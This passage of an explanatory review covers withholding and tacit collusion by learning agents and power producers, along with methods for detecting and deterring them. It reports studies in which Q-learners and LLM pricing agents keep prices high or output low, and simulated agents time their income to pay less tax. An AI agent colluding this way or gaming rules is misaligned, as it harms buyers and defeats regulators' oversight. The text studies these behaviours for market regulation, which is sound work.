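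Producing 30 units always pays better than producing 22.5. Suppose, though, that each agent last tried 30 when its rival was also producing 30, so its estimate for that choice is $900. If both later happen to produce 22.5, each earns $1,012.50 and stays there because its estimate for 30 is lower. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent would have to try 30 seven more times, with its rival still at 22.5, before its estimate rose above $1,012.50. Researchers usually make such agents experiment less as training goes on, so an agent may never try 30 that many times.

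Here each agent is relying on an outdated number rather than deterring the other. Retraining the agents at a fixed price would not reveal this, because both colluding and badly informed agents would learn to produce more. A more useful test is to force one agent to raise its output and watch how its rival responds. A badly informed rival has no reason to punish the change, but the price-setting programs studied by Calvano and colleagues did punish such deviations, as did the generators in two of Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's scenarios. Some agents therefore seem to withhold because they are colluding, and others because they are badly informed.

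The dispute is harder to settle for language models. Deshpande and Jacobson argue that their agents could have found the Nash outcome but deliberately held back. They found that the agents almost always invested close to the best amount, and calculated that if all the agents had switched to best responses, output would have come within 1% of the Nash quantities in a few rounds.

Neither point is conclusive. The best investment was the maximum allowed, and the prompt told each agent that it had invested the maximum last time. The best responses were calculated using the price formula, which the agents didn't have. Producing too little also cost an agent little profit. With two firms, an agent that produced 20% less than the Nash quantity while its rival's output stayed the same would have lost less than 3% of its profit.

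The comparison with simple programs is better evidence. The same model reached the Nash outcome against those programs but stayed below it against copies of itself. Random mistakes alone would not explain that difference. Still, if two agents happen to cut output in the same round, both will earn more profit, and they may learn to cut further without any threat or plan. Deshpande and Jacobson cite research showing that learning programs can start to cooperate this way. They did not force an agent to deviate, and they leave open whether the restraint rested on threats or on a kind of trust. Their experiments ended in March 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

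Buyers pay the same price whether the cause is an outdated estimate or agents that have learned to punish each other. The right remedy depends on the cause, because more exploration can correct an outdated estimate but may not stop such agents.

### Agents that cannot learn to collude

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that a large class of learning agents end up competing. They call an action *empirically dominated* if one other action would have earned more in almost every past round. A *domination-avoiding* agent learns to almost never choose such actions.

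Suppose the two sellers in the last example have both produced 22.5 units for a long time. Producing 30 would have earned more in every round, so a domination-avoiding agent has to stop producing 22.5.

Nisan and Zerah show that when one agent abandons a bad action, other agents' actions that made sense only in response to it become bad too, and those agents abandon them as well. This holds for any number of agents in any game with a finite number of actions.

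The same steps work in the two-seller quantity market when sellers can choose from a fine grid of outputs:

1. Producing more than 45 units never pays, because 45 is the best output even if the rival produces nothing.
2. Once neither seller exceeds 45, producing less than 22.5 never pays.
3. Once neither seller goes below 22.5, producing more than 33.75 never pays.
4. Once neither seller exceeds 33.75, producing less than 28.125 never pays.

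The range keeps narrowing around 30, the Nash quantity. But with three sellers, it stops narrowing after the first step. Two rivals producing 45 each would fill the market, so even producing nothing could be a sensible response.

Nisan and Zerah apply their theorem to two identical sellers that compete on price. Buyers shift gradually towards the cheaper seller, and each seller chooses from a finite list that includes prices above and below the competitive one. In the long run, both sellers almost always charge within two price steps of the competitive price.

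Many standard learning rules qualify, including some that use information about past rounds, but low regret alone is not enough. Suppose two sellers with no costs share a fixed number of customers, and the competitive price is $2. Both charge $100 in 100 of every 101 rounds and $10,000 in the remaining round. Each earns about $99 per round for each customer in the market. A seller that always charged about $95 would win nearly every customer but earn only about $94. One that always charged just under $10,000 would sell almost nothing in most rounds and also earn slightly less than $99. Since no fixed price would have done better, both sellers have low regret at prices far above the competitive level.

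This kind of collusion is harder to sustain when sellers choose quantities. In *No Regret Learning in Oligopolies*, Nadav and Piliouras (2010) proved that low-regret sellers in a standard Cournot market end up at the Nash equilibrium.

The main gap in Nisan and Zerah's result is that it doesn't cover agents with foresight. A Q-learner that values future rewards may give up profit today to avoid a price war tomorrow, so it doesn't avoid empirically dominated actions. Nisan and Zerah expect sufficiently clever agents to be able to collude for the same reason. The proof may also not cover Q-learners without foresight if they stop exploring, as in the example with the outdated $900 estimate.

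### Operators who mislead their own agents

Even agents that can't collude rely on their operators to tell them their costs. In the two-seller market, both operators could tell their agents that a unit costs $32.50 when it actually costs $10. Domination-avoiding agents would then settle on the Nash quantities for the false costs, 22.5 units each, and the operators would share the monopoly profit.

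Each operator would have a reason to break this arrangement. In Kolumbus and Nisan's Cournot example, where the true cost is 1/2, a firm that reports a cost of *r* while its rival is honest earns

r × (3/2 − 2r)/9

This is highest when *r* is 3/8, below the true cost. The false cost commits the agent to a high output, much as a forward sale would, and the firm does as well as if it could choose its output first.

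The incentive reverses when firms set prices. Suppose two online services cost nothing to supply, and each one's sales are

112 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price

When both firms report their costs honestly, both agents charge about $37.33 and each firm earns $2,788. If one firm falsely tells its agent that each sale costs $5, its agent charges $40 and the rival's agent responds by charging $38. The first firm's sales fall from about 75 to 70, but its profit rises to $2,800. The rival gains more, earning $2,888. If both firms lie in this way, each earns about $2,901.

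Here an operator can profit by having its agent withhold, even without an agreement with its rival, because the rival's agent responds to a higher price by raising its own. Fershtman and Judd (1987) found the same contrast in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, where owners choose how to reward their managers. Owners encourage managers to sell more when their firms compete on quantity and to sell less when they compete on price.

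### Agents that move their income to pay less tax

Learned agents can also respond strategically to a tax system. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained agents to gather materials, trade them and build houses in a simulated economy. Another learned agent set the rates for each tax year, aiming for both high output and equal incomes.

Some agents learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which reduced their average tax rate. This works when the tax rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first $100 a year and 20% on anything above that. An agent that earns $100 in each of two years pays $80 in total. If it earns nothing in one year and $200 in the other, it pays $60.

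These agents shifted their income between years, which does not necessarily reduce their total earnings. Agents may also work less when taxes are high, but this is not withholding if they do so only because the extra work is no longer worth it. An agent would clearly be withholding if it earned less in one year so that the tax-setter would choose lower rates for the next. Alternating incomes are not evidence of this, since agents could save tax by alternating even if the rates never changed.

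## Telling withholding from inability, breakdown and ordinary competition

An outside observer can see what a seller supplied but has to infer what it could have supplied. Suppose a gas-fired power station stands idle at 6 p.m., when electricity sells for €300 per megawatt-hour and the station's fuel costs €100. Its owner may be withholding, but the station may also have broken down, or the owner may have promised to keep it in reserve. If the high price lasts only two hours, starting the station may cost more than it would earn. The observer may also have the fuel cost wrong.

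Nobody can rerun the evening with the price fixed to see whether the station would have run, so an observer has to estimate what its owner would have done. A high price is not enough to show withholding, because prices also rise when supply is genuinely short.

### Comparing power stations with their costs

Coal and gas stations are the easiest sellers to check for withholding, because fuel prices are public and researchers can estimate how much fuel each station burns. Xu and colleagues studied 40 such units in Germany from 2019 to 2024.

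**Estimate competitive output.** For each unit, a computer model chose the operating hours that would earn the most if the unit had no effect on the price. Profit in each hour was

price × output − running cost × output − any start-up cost

The researchers ran the model 1,000 times with slightly different fuel costs, efficiency and start-up needs. They kept only the hours in which at least 95% of the runs agreed on whether the unit should be on. The real units matched the model in 82.5% of those hours. In 8.0% they were idle when they should have run, and in 9.5% they ran when they should have been idle.

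**Measure the gain from moving the price.** The owner's gain from withholding one megawatt is

price rise per megawatt withheld × (company's output − amount sold forward) − (price − unit's running cost)

This is the condition for a single seller with forward contracts, applied to each unit in each hour. Xu and colleagues estimated the price rise from how prices had risen with demand, net of wind and solar output, in periods with similar fuel prices.

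The researchers couldn't see the companies' forward contracts, so they assumed that each company had sold its average output for the month in advance, with separate averages for peak and off-peak hours. In hours when a company produces less than it has sold forward, it prefers a low price and may even run a unit at a loss to push the price down.

One test for withholding is whether units stand idle more often when there is more to gain from it. The odds that a unit stood idle when it should have run rose by 1.0% for each extra euro of gain. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For units that ran at a loss, the increase was 0.3% per euro. The table shows what the model predicts for a unit that should be running.

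| Price rise per megawatt withheld | Output not sold forward | Unit's margin | Owner's gain per megawatt withheld | Chance that the unit stands idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.008 | 800 MWh | €100 | −€94 | 11% |
| €0.008 | 800 MWh | €1 | €5 | 25% |
| €0.04 | 800 MWh | €1 | €31 | 30% |
| €0.04 | 4,900 MWh | €1 | €195 | 70% |

Gains as large as those in the last row were extremely rare, and withholding was profitable in only 18% of the hours studied. But the link between gain and idleness appeared in all six years. Ten of the 15 companies showed both patterns, and the other five showed one. Xu and colleagues interpret this as evidence of systematic abuse, and estimate that withholding raised the hourly price by an average of €4 per megawatt-hour.

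Part of the pattern may have an innocent explanation. Between the first two rows of the table, the chance that a unit stands idle more than doubles only because its margin falls from €100 to €1. An honest owner would also be more likely to leave a unit idle at a thin margin if its costs were a little higher than the researchers estimated. The 95% rule removes many of these cases, but not those where the cost estimate is badly wrong.

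The other rows change the price effect and the company's exposure to the price, which should matter only to an owner that wants to move the price. But the regression combines all of these into a single gain, so it can't show which of them owners responded to. The gain also explains only a small part of what the units did. The model predicts that a unit that should be running stands idle 24% of the time even when withholding would gain its owner nothing.

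The method can also miss withholding. It counts only units that were completely off, and it treats every reported breakdown as genuine. Xu and colleagues cite the British generating company InterGen, which falsely declared capacity unavailable during peak winter hours in 2016 and profited from the apparent shortage. A study that accepted those reports would have missed the withholding. Ofgem made InterGen pay £37 million.

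### When imports run short

If Germany can't import much more electricity, foreign sellers can't replace what a German company withholds, so the company's residual demand is steeper and withholding raises the price more. In a follow-up study, *Competitive effects of transmission constraints in the German electricity market*, Xu and Stiewe (2026) measured how much more the country could have imported in each hour from 2022 to 2024 and compared this with the behaviour of 25 units.

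When there was already little room for imports, losing another gigawatt raised the odds of suspected withholding by 15%. For a unit with a 50% chance of standing idle, that would raise the chance to 53.5%. When there was little room for exports, losing another gigawatt raised by 16% the odds that a unit ran at an apparent loss.

Withholding can itself increase imports, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. Xu and Stiewe therefore relied on changes in the room for imports that came from wind, sunshine and demand in neighbouring countries, which German power companies don't control. They also did not treat a unit as suspect when they could see that the grid operator had ordered it to cut output.

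These results fit the theory better than they fit a simple explanation based on thin margins, because prices are usually higher when imports run short, which gives an honest owner more reason to run. But the results depend on a correction. A simpler regression showed no significant effect of import room on withholding, which Xu and Stiewe attribute to gaps in their import data. They also warn that expensive stations often run when imports are high. If the model underestimates those stations' costs, it will wrongly flag them most often when imports are short.

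### Checking the reasons for an outage

Authorities can ask companies for information that outside researchers don't have. In November and December 2024, during spells with little wind or sun, German electricity prices reached €936 per megawatt-hour, compared with an average of about €79 that year. Early media reports suggested that a lot of capacity had stood idle. The federal cartel office (Bundeskartellamt) and the network regulator (Bundesnetzagentur) investigated the five most expensive days and published *Results of the investigation into price peaks in short-term electricity trading* (2025).

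Public data had greatly overstated the idle capacity. They left out 11 to 12 gigawatts that power stations were feeding into industrial, railway and local grids. Another 11 gigawatts or so of biomass, hydropower and other plants was listed as capacity but had never served the market.

The five largest producers left very little capacity unused. The capacity they reported as available but did not run averaged about 170 megawatts in the early evening of 6 November and about 410 megawatts in the late afternoon of 12 December. Most of it was storage or costly, flexible plant that companies tend to sell closer to delivery. On 12 December, prices closer to delivery were much lower. One company had also listed capacity as available by mistake.

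It was harder to check the capacity that companies had reported as unavailable. When a company blamed a contract to provide reserves, the cartel office compared its claim with the results of the reserve auctions. When a company blamed the need to supply heat, the office asked smaller operators how they could run similar stations. It also checked technical details such as start-up times. The office found no false reports, but the two authorities acknowledge that they can't be certain about every outage.

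This doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues, who looked for a tendency over six years. The authorities examined five days, and the cartel office looked more narrowly for a dominant company that left available, profitable capacity unused. The network regulator did find that some bidders had asked for more than their running costs, which is not illegal in itself, and it was still looking into some matters when it announced the results (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025).

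Italy's energy regulator, ARERA (2025), concluded that economic withholding had probably affected the country's electricity prices in 2023 and 2024. It simulated the day-ahead market with companies' offers replaced by their estimated costs, then compared the simulated prices with the real ones.

The result is sensitive to the cost estimates. Lo Schiavo reports in *ARERA’S Investigation on Economic withholding in the Italian Day-Ahead Electricity Market (2023-2024)* that the estimated effect ranges from €4 to €12 per megawatt-hour, depending on the year, the region and the assumed costs of gas-fired stations. Generating companies strongly disputed the findings.

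Identifying withholding by wind and solar owners requires knowing how much they expected to produce. ARERA did not yet have the forecasts, so it assumed that owners had offered exactly what they expected to generate, and it treated any unsold offer priced above zero as a sign of withholding. Under this assumption, an owner that asked a higher price because it was unsure about the wind and might not be able to deliver would appear to be withholding.

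### Learning from past cases

Another approach is to train a program on cases that authorities have already investigated. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Proz and Huber, 2025) does this with two Italian cases. Both involved the day-ahead market, where all successful sellers receive the same price, and the balancing market, where the grid operator buys what it still needs shortly before delivery and pays each seller the price it asked.

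In Campania in 2010, three companies owned the only four units running in the local area on Sundays and holidays. They priced all four out of the day-ahead market, so the grid operator had to start at least one of them at the last minute. The companies took turns and received about two and a half times the day-ahead price on average. The market operator suspected nothing until an anonymous tip led to an investigation, which uncovered secret communications.

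In Brindisi in 2016, the larger of two companies began withholding on its own, and the other later joined in. Balancing costs were €320 million higher than the year before. Investigators found no communication between the companies and did not charge them with collusion. One company agreed to preventive measures, and the authorities decided that the other's market position was too weak to make it liable. Proz and Huber still train their program to treat the period as collusive.

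The program relies on *screens*, which are statistics computed from market data to flag conduct that deserves investigation. Twelve of them, familiar from research on cartels in other industries, describe the prices that sellers ask in the balancing market, such as how widely they vary and how far apart the two lowest offers are. Proz and Huber added four for the day-ahead market:

- the number of offers and the total quantity offered, which fall when sellers withhold physically
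- the number of accepted offers and the total quantity accepted, which fall when sellers ask too much

Five standard prediction methods each estimate the probability of collusion in an hourly tender, and the program takes a weighted average. It flags the tender if the average is above 50%. Proz and Huber trained it on three quarters of the tenders and tested it on the rest, repeating this with ten random splits. Half the tenders in each dataset were collusive, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

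| Case and sellers included in the balancing data | Tenders | Price screens only | Withholding screens only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campania, the four suspect units | 37 | 61% | 70% | 79% |
| Brindisi, the four suspect units | 136 | 90% | 92% | 96% |
| Campania, all sellers in the zone | 428 | 99.9% | 84% | 99.8% |
| Brindisi, all sellers in the zone | 490 | 98% | 89% | 98% |

The withholding screens helped when the balancing data covered only the suspect units. When the data covered all sellers, the older price screens were nearly perfect on their own.

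These figures are weak evidence of how the program would do on a new case. There were only 37 tenders, so each test used about nine, and a single mistake changed the accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Proz and Huber warn that a program trained on so few cases may be *overfitting*, or learning details that don't apply elsewhere.

The random splits make this problem easy to miss, because they put hours from the same episode into both the training and the test data. All the competitive tenders also came from after the suspected conduct ended. The Brindisi period ran from 21 April to 15 June, so the program could partly be learning to tell spring from the rest of the year. A drop in offers might also reflect maintenance. A harder test would be to train the program on Campania and test it on Brindisi.

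Even an accurate program for detecting withholding can produce mostly false alarms if withholding is rare. Suppose sellers withhold in 100 of 10,000 hours and the program is right 95% of the time, whether or not they are withholding. It flags 95 of the 100 hours with withholding and 495 of the 9,900 hours without it, so about five in six of its alarms are wrong. The program can help investigators decide where to look, but a flag is weak evidence against a particular company.

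### When only prices are visible

Outsiders can't see how many Uber drivers are online, so they can't tell directly whether drivers have logged off to raise fares. Schröder and colleagues looked for signs of it in the fares alone. Over nearly four weeks in 2019, they collected about 28 million fare estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas.

They found the surge fee by subtracting each trip's ordinary cost, which depends on its length and the traffic, from its price. They then divided the surge fee by the ordinary cost and measured how much this ratio changed from one minute to the next. If the surge fee on a trip that ordinarily costs $20 rises from $4 to $6, the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.3, a change of 0.1.

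Traffic conditions change gradually, whereas surge fees can jump within a minute. For each route, Schröder and colleagues therefore divided the changes into three groups: no change, small changes that follow a narrow bell curve, and large changes that follow a wide one. The statistical model is

share of changes of a given size = w₀ × (no change) + w₁ × (narrow curve) + w₂ × (wide curve)

where the three weights add up to 1. The weight w₂ shows how often the fare jumps, and the width of the wide curve shows how big the jumps are.

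The researchers then compared each route with the one from Reagan National Airport, where there is good evidence that drivers had switched off their apps together. Routes in Johannesburg and Brussels had no significant surges, and one in San Francisco had large but infrequent ones. Routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai had frequent, large surges like those at Reagan National.

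That similarity would be strong evidence only if fares rarely jumped this way for other reasons, and nobody knows how often they do. The two measures describe the size and frequency of the jumps but not their cause. One of the New York routes starts at a station, where each arriving train may bring a burst of riders. Pricing software could also overreact to small changes in the number of free drivers. One confirmed case is too few to estimate how often the method would be wrong.

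Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove drivers caused all these surges, and that confirming it may require data on the drivers themselves. Uber could check whether many drivers in one place logged off within the same minute and returned as soon as the fare rose. An outsider could at least compare surges with train timetables or concert end times, which might rule out some innocent explanations.

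### Batteries and the cost of waiting

A battery's main cost of selling electricity now is that it can't sell the same electricity later, so there is no fuel bill to compare with its asking price. Suppose a battery holds one megawatt-hour, the price at 5 p.m. is $100, and the owner thinks the price at 8 p.m. is equally likely to be $300 or $60, an average of $180. Even an owner with no influence on the price should refuse to sell at 5 p.m. for less than $180.

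If the evening price turns out to be $60, the owner will appear to have withheld at a loss. An owner with a large battery fleet could refuse to sell at 5 p.m. to raise the price and then cite the same forecast in its defence. *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that grid operators have a clear, falsifiable way to recognise withholding by conventional power stations, but not by batteries. *Locational Energy Storage Bid Bounds for Facilitating Social Welfare Convergence* (2025) similarly describes it as extremely difficult to tell an attempt to use market power from waiting for a better opportunity.

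This difficulty arises in California, where battery owners have to offer their full capacity, so they can't withhold physically, but may ask for a price that reflects what they expect to earn later. *Comparative Withholding Behavior Analysis of Historical Energy Storage Bids in California* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 months of these offers with the best offers a battery could have made if its owner had known all the prices in advance and had no effect on them.

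The real asking prices were often much higher. They averaged around $200 for most of the day and fell sharply in the late evening, when owners usually wanted to sell. The offers that would have been best in hindsight were much steadier. Ma and colleagues conclude that owners mainly use high prices to keep their batteries out of the market at certain times, and that their offers don't reflect accurate forecasts.

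On one August day, the price spiked between 4 and 5 p.m., but the average battery offer was still about $550, and batteries supplied less than 500 megawatts. Between 6 and 9 p.m. they supplied more than 2,500 megawatts, although the price had fallen to around $100. Supplying more during the spike would have benefited most battery owners as well as buyers. Ma and colleagues think the owners probably hadn't expected the spike. This looks more like poor forecasting than a successful attempt to raise the price.

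Owners also asked for higher prices on days with price spikes. They may have been using market power, but an honest owner who expected a spike would do the same. Ma and colleagues note that it is unfair to judge owners directly against hindsight, since they have to make offers without knowing future prices.

Comparing large and small owners would be more telling. Brock and colleagues simulated a market with 48 identical batteries and varied only who owned them, from one company with all 48 to 48 companies with one each. They trained each owner's strategy to maximise that owner's revenue. As ownership became more concentrated, the batteries charged and discharged more slowly, which kept price differences larger. Storage revenue and the fuel cost of meeting demand both rose. Since the batteries and demand were the same each time, the difference came entirely from market power.

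One test with real data would be whether large owners ask for more than small ones with similar batteries in the same place. Ma and colleagues couldn't do this because California's published figures combine all owners. Even if large owners did ask for more, they might just have better forecasts. Another possible test, from earlier work they cite, is whether an owner asks for more than the highest price it could reasonably expect that day. Waiting for a better price can't easily explain such an offer, but an owner could still withhold by asking for slightly less than that.

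### Rerunning the market with trained agents

Researchers can stop a trained agent from learning, copy it, put it in the same situation repeatedly and force it to act differently, none of which they can do with a company. Calvano and colleagues used such a test to gather evidence that Q-learners punish undercutting. When they forced one agent to cut its price for a single round, its rival cut its price too, and then both returned to their earlier high prices.

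Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents. Each agent chose from 15 prices after seeing both agents' prices from the previous round, so it could face 225 different situations. The researchers froze the agents' tables after two million rounds of training. Prices averaged 0.67 on a scale from 0 (the Nash price) to 1 (the monopoly price).

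The original result held up. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the agents returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. In 92% of pairs, the agent that cut its price later lost more than it had gained from the cut. But further tests suggested that the agents had not learned to punish undercutting.

The researchers forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival, yet the rival cut its price in 960 pairs. This shows that a price cut after a forced change need not be aimed at undercutting. It doesn't alone rule out punishment, since a strategy could respond to any change from the usual prices.

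The return to high prices also had a simpler explanation. Once the tables are frozen, the last two prices fully determine the next two. In each of 914 pairs, all 225 starting situations eventually led to the same price or repeating cycle of prices, so those agents would have returned to it after any disturbance. Pairs of random tables also returned to their earlier prices about 70% of the time, though more slowly.

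Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then replayed the agents against fixed opponents. One opponent charged a high price until the agent undercut it, then charged the Nash price permanently. An agent that understood the threat would not have undercut this opponent, but 77% of the agents did so within four rounds. The researchers also paired agents with unfamiliar partners from different training runs, and the average on the price scale fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

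The most direct test was to calculate each agent's best plan against its frozen partner. If the threat of retaliation were holding prices up, no plan should have beaten the agent's current behaviour. The best plan earned 17.5% more on average, and only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already following their best plan. The single price cut in the original test didn't raise profits, but a longer plan that took the partner's response into account usually did. The agents never found these plans because they had stopped exploring.

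The agents could have used punishment strategies but hadn't learned them. The researchers wrote two such strategies by hand in tables the same size as the agents', and both worked, so none of this was due to the agents' limited design.

The audit is limited to one simple type of agent in one simulated market, and no learning agent could be expected to calculate a perfect plan. The agents' responses did make the most obvious deviation unprofitable, so they may still have had some stabilising effect. The results were similar when the researchers trained five pairs using Calvano and colleagues' own stopping rule, although the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%.

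Even so, the audit weakens the earlier argument that an agent which responds to a forced deviation is probably colluding and not just badly informed. These agents responded and were still badly informed. In the experiment with electricity generators on a network, punishment disappeared once the agents lost their memory and foresight, which is a useful extra check. But every forced change benefited the generator making it, so the experiment can't show whether rivals would have reacted the same way to a change that helped them.

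The same tests would work for agents that choose quantities. In the two-seller market, where each agent might produce 22.5 units instead of the Nash quantity of 30, a researcher could force one agent to produce 30 units in one run and 15 in another. If its rival increases output both times, the response isn't clear evidence of punishment. The researcher could then calculate whether the agent would earn more over time by producing more. If it would, the threat of retaliation doesn't explain why it holds back.

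The reason an agent produces too little matters for inferring intent. If the only reason is that it relies on an outdated estimate, it isn't withholding, even if its operator profits. To tell the difference, an investigator would need a copy of the agent and a realistic simulation of its market, because sales records show only how the agent behaved with the rivals it actually faced.

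## Rules that make withholding unprofitable, and their limits

Investigators may never find out why a power station stood idle or why an agent produced too little. A good rule can avoid the question by making withholding unprofitable, though all the rules described here have drawbacks. Forward contracts reduce the number of units on which a seller gains from a higher price. Other rules limit the price rise, make it harder for sellers to cooperate, or tie one agent's reward to what another agent does.

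### Caps and the duty to offer

The simplest rule caps the price sellers may ask. In Anderson's two-generator example, buyers need 20 megawatts from Unit A whatever it charges. Unit A earns $1,600 with a cap of $100 and $600 with a cap of $50. The gain from a high offer disappears only if the cap equals Unit A's own cost of $20.

A cap that low would shut out useful stations. A station with fuel costs of $60 won't run under a $50 cap, even if buyers would pay more. Even a cap that covers every station's fuel costs can be too low, because stations also have fixed costs. A station that runs 20 hours a year and has annual fixed costs of $40,000 per megawatt must earn $2,000 per megawatt-hour on top of its fuel costs. Some countries therefore pay stations separately for being available, as Britain does through its capacity auctions. But Ofgem's warning about withholding concerned those auctions,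 so a cap in one market can move the problem to another.

Caps are a particular problem for batteries. Suppose a battery owner expects to sell at 8 p.m. for an average of $180, and the price at 5 p.m. is $160. If a cap stops the owner from asking more than $150 at 5 p.m., the battery sells too early, leaving less electricity for the evening.

A cap also doesn't stop sellers from keeping capacity off the market. Some markets therefore require sellers to offer all their available capacity, as California does with batteries. This requirement needs a price limit, because a seller could otherwise comply by asking a price too high for anyone to accept. It also needs an exception for breakdowns, which gives sellers a reason to fake breakdowns, as InterGen did.

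The duty can also hurt honest owners. If a 50-megawatt station costs $5,000 to start and earns a margin of $40 per megawatt-hour, its owner loses $3,000 by running it for one hour. The market operator has to let owners include start-up costs in their offers or reimburse them.

### Replacing excessive bids

Several US grid operators replace high offers automatically, but only when those offers have a large effect on the price. New York's operator uses a test that works roughly like this:

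1. **Set a reference level.** The operator estimates what each unit would ask in a competitive market. It usually relies on the unit's accepted offers from competitive periods in the previous 90 days, adjusted for fuel prices.
2. **Test the seller's conduct.** An offer fails if it exceeds the reference level by more than 300% or $100 per megawatt-hour, whichever is lower. Stricter limits apply where power lines are often full.
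3. **Test the impact.** The operator calculates the market price with the failed offers and again with reference levels in their place. The offers fail this test too if they raise the price by more than 200% or $100, whichever is lower.
4. **Replace the offers.** If both tests fail, the operator puts the reference levels in place of the offers and uses the resulting price.

Nobody has to prove intent, and the correction comes before buyers pay. But a seller that knows the thresholds can stay just below them. Anderson tested this in the two-generator market, with both thresholds set at 100%.

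| Unit A's offer | Market price | A's profit | B's profit | Buyers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20, its true cost | $20 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| $100, with no test | $100 | $1,600 | $2,400 | $5,000 |
| $100, replaced by $20 | $20 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| $40, just within the limits | $40 | $400 | $600 | $2,000 |

The test removes three quarters of A's gain, but buyers still pay twice the competitive price. New York's standard limits would be looser here and would let A offer $80 and earn $1,200. Anderson assumes that A can predict the reference levels and the market outcome perfectly, so a real seller might leave a safety margin.

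Tighter thresholds reduce the gain from withholding, but they also override more honest offers. With a 10% threshold, A could gain only $40. If A's fuel cost rose to $25 before the operator updated the reference level, though, the operator would replace an honest offer of $25 with $20, and A would lose $5 on every megawatt-hour.

Basing reference levels on past offers gives sellers another way to raise their offers. If the operator accepts A's $80 offers and then counts them as competitive, the reference level rises and A can ask for more. This is the ratchet effect in reverse, because the seller now gains from a target that follows its own behaviour. Using only offers from competitive periods helps, if the operator can identify those periods.

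### The European ban on manipulation

European law relies more on investigating conduct after it happens. REMIT, the EU regulation on wholesale energy markets, bans orders that send misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that hold the price at an artificial level. In 2019, ACER expanded its guidance on capacity withholding and listed the practice as one that could count as manipulation, the Lithuanian energy regulator noted in *ACER updates the 4th Edition of its Guidance* (VERT, 2019).

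ACER revised the guidance again in December 2024, after changes to the regulation that extended reporting to new products and algorithmic trading. The guidance is not binding, according to *ACER updates its guidance documents to reflect changes* (VERT, 2024). It is meant to help national regulators apply the law in the same way. In late October 2026, ACER (2026) was still referring companies to the 6.1st edition. It also reported that Estonia's competition authority had found that a bid broke the ban because it sent a misleading signal and directly influenced the price.

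A ban without fixed thresholds is harder to game than New York's test, because a seller can't make itself safe by asking one dollar less than the limit. It is also harder for honest sellers to follow. An owner might keep a station out of the day-ahead market because it expects a higher price in the balancing market. This is ordinary business if the balancing price will be high whatever the owner does, but it is withholding if the price will be high only because the station is missing, as in the Campania case. The bidding records may look the same in both cases.

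### Changing who meets whom

Sellers cooperate more easily when they keep meeting the same rivals, so a platform that decides who competes with whom could make cooperation harder by reshuffling them. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment registered in September 2026.

Four agents competed in pairs, using Q-learning tables to set their prices. In half the runs, each agent kept the same partner for all 8,000 rounds. In the other half, the researchers re-paired the agents at random about every 50 rounds. The researchers measured profit on a scale from 0 (the Nash equilibrium) to 1 (monopoly).

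Profit averaged 0.27 higher with permanent partners and was higher in all 20 pairs of runs. The prices the agents settled on rose by 17% of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. The agents never chose how much to supply, so whether reshuffling would also stop agents from cutting output is still untested.

The effect did not depend on punishment. Permanent partners still raised profits, by 0.52 at the end of training, when agents couldn't see their rivals' prices and so couldn't respond to a price cut. When agents could see those prices, the final difference was 0.15, which could have been due to chance.

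Arslan and colleagues suggest that permanent partners mislead each other by accident. When one agent happens to try a high price, the other earns more and credits its own choice. If the same two agents keep meeting, their estimates can drift upwards together. About half of the predictions the researchers drew from this theory were correct. In most cases where agents with permanent partners couldn't see their rivals' prices, an agent could have earned more immediately by cutting its own price. This looks like the outdated-estimate problem from the two-seller quantity market, and meeting several rivals may correct it.

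Reshuffling should also weaken deliberate collusion, including collusion on output. Suppose each pair of sellers forms its own two-seller quantity market, and a seller meets any particular rival again with probability m each period. If the rival punishes a deviation only when the two meet again, holding back is worthwhile when

D − C ≤ m × δ/(1 − δ) × (C − N)

Sellers with a permanent partner can sustain cooperation if their discount factor δ is at least 0.53. Random pairing raises this threshold to 0.77 with four sellers and 0.91 with ten, so very patient sellers can still cooperate. Random pairing also does little to prevent cooperation if everyone can see who deviated, because the next rival can then punish the deviator.

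A platform may not have to reshuffle often. In a simpler version of the experiment, a one-in-four chance of re-pairing an agent at each opportunity lowered profits as much as re-pairing it every time. But re-pairing requires enough rivals, and it has no effect with only two agents because they are always paired with each other again. A grid operator also can't reshuffle power stations behind a congested line.

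It is unclear how far the result extends to other agents. Untrained Qwen2.5 language models also charged more with permanent partners when their prompts left out the rival's price, but two other model families did not. The experiment also does not account for the drawbacks of reshuffling, such as separating a client and a contractor who work well together.

### Warnings, fines and a new competitor

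Regulators can also try to stop cooperation by warning agents or fining them. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tried both on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the price-setting market used by Fish and colleagues. Without intervention, agents given the prompt that encouraged higher prices averaged 0.57 on a scale from 0 (the Nash price) to 1 (the monopoly price). A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 0.24. A penalty that grew with past overcharging reduced it to 0.08, although nobody told the agents how the penalty worked.

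Adding a third seller that chose prices at random had the largest effect, pushing prices below the new Nash level. But a regulator would need a real company willing to sell at those prices. The penalty is also hard to copy, because the regulator has to know the Nash and monopoly prices to calculate it. These results are preliminary, because each condition had only seven runs.

In *Institutional AI* (January 2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested published rules in a Cournot market, using the game in which Lin and colleagues had found that two firms tended to divide two products between them. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of themselves and against the other two.

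The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts contained a written ban on colluding and dividing the market. In the third, a program checked each round for signs of coordination and applied a published series of sanctions:

- a warning
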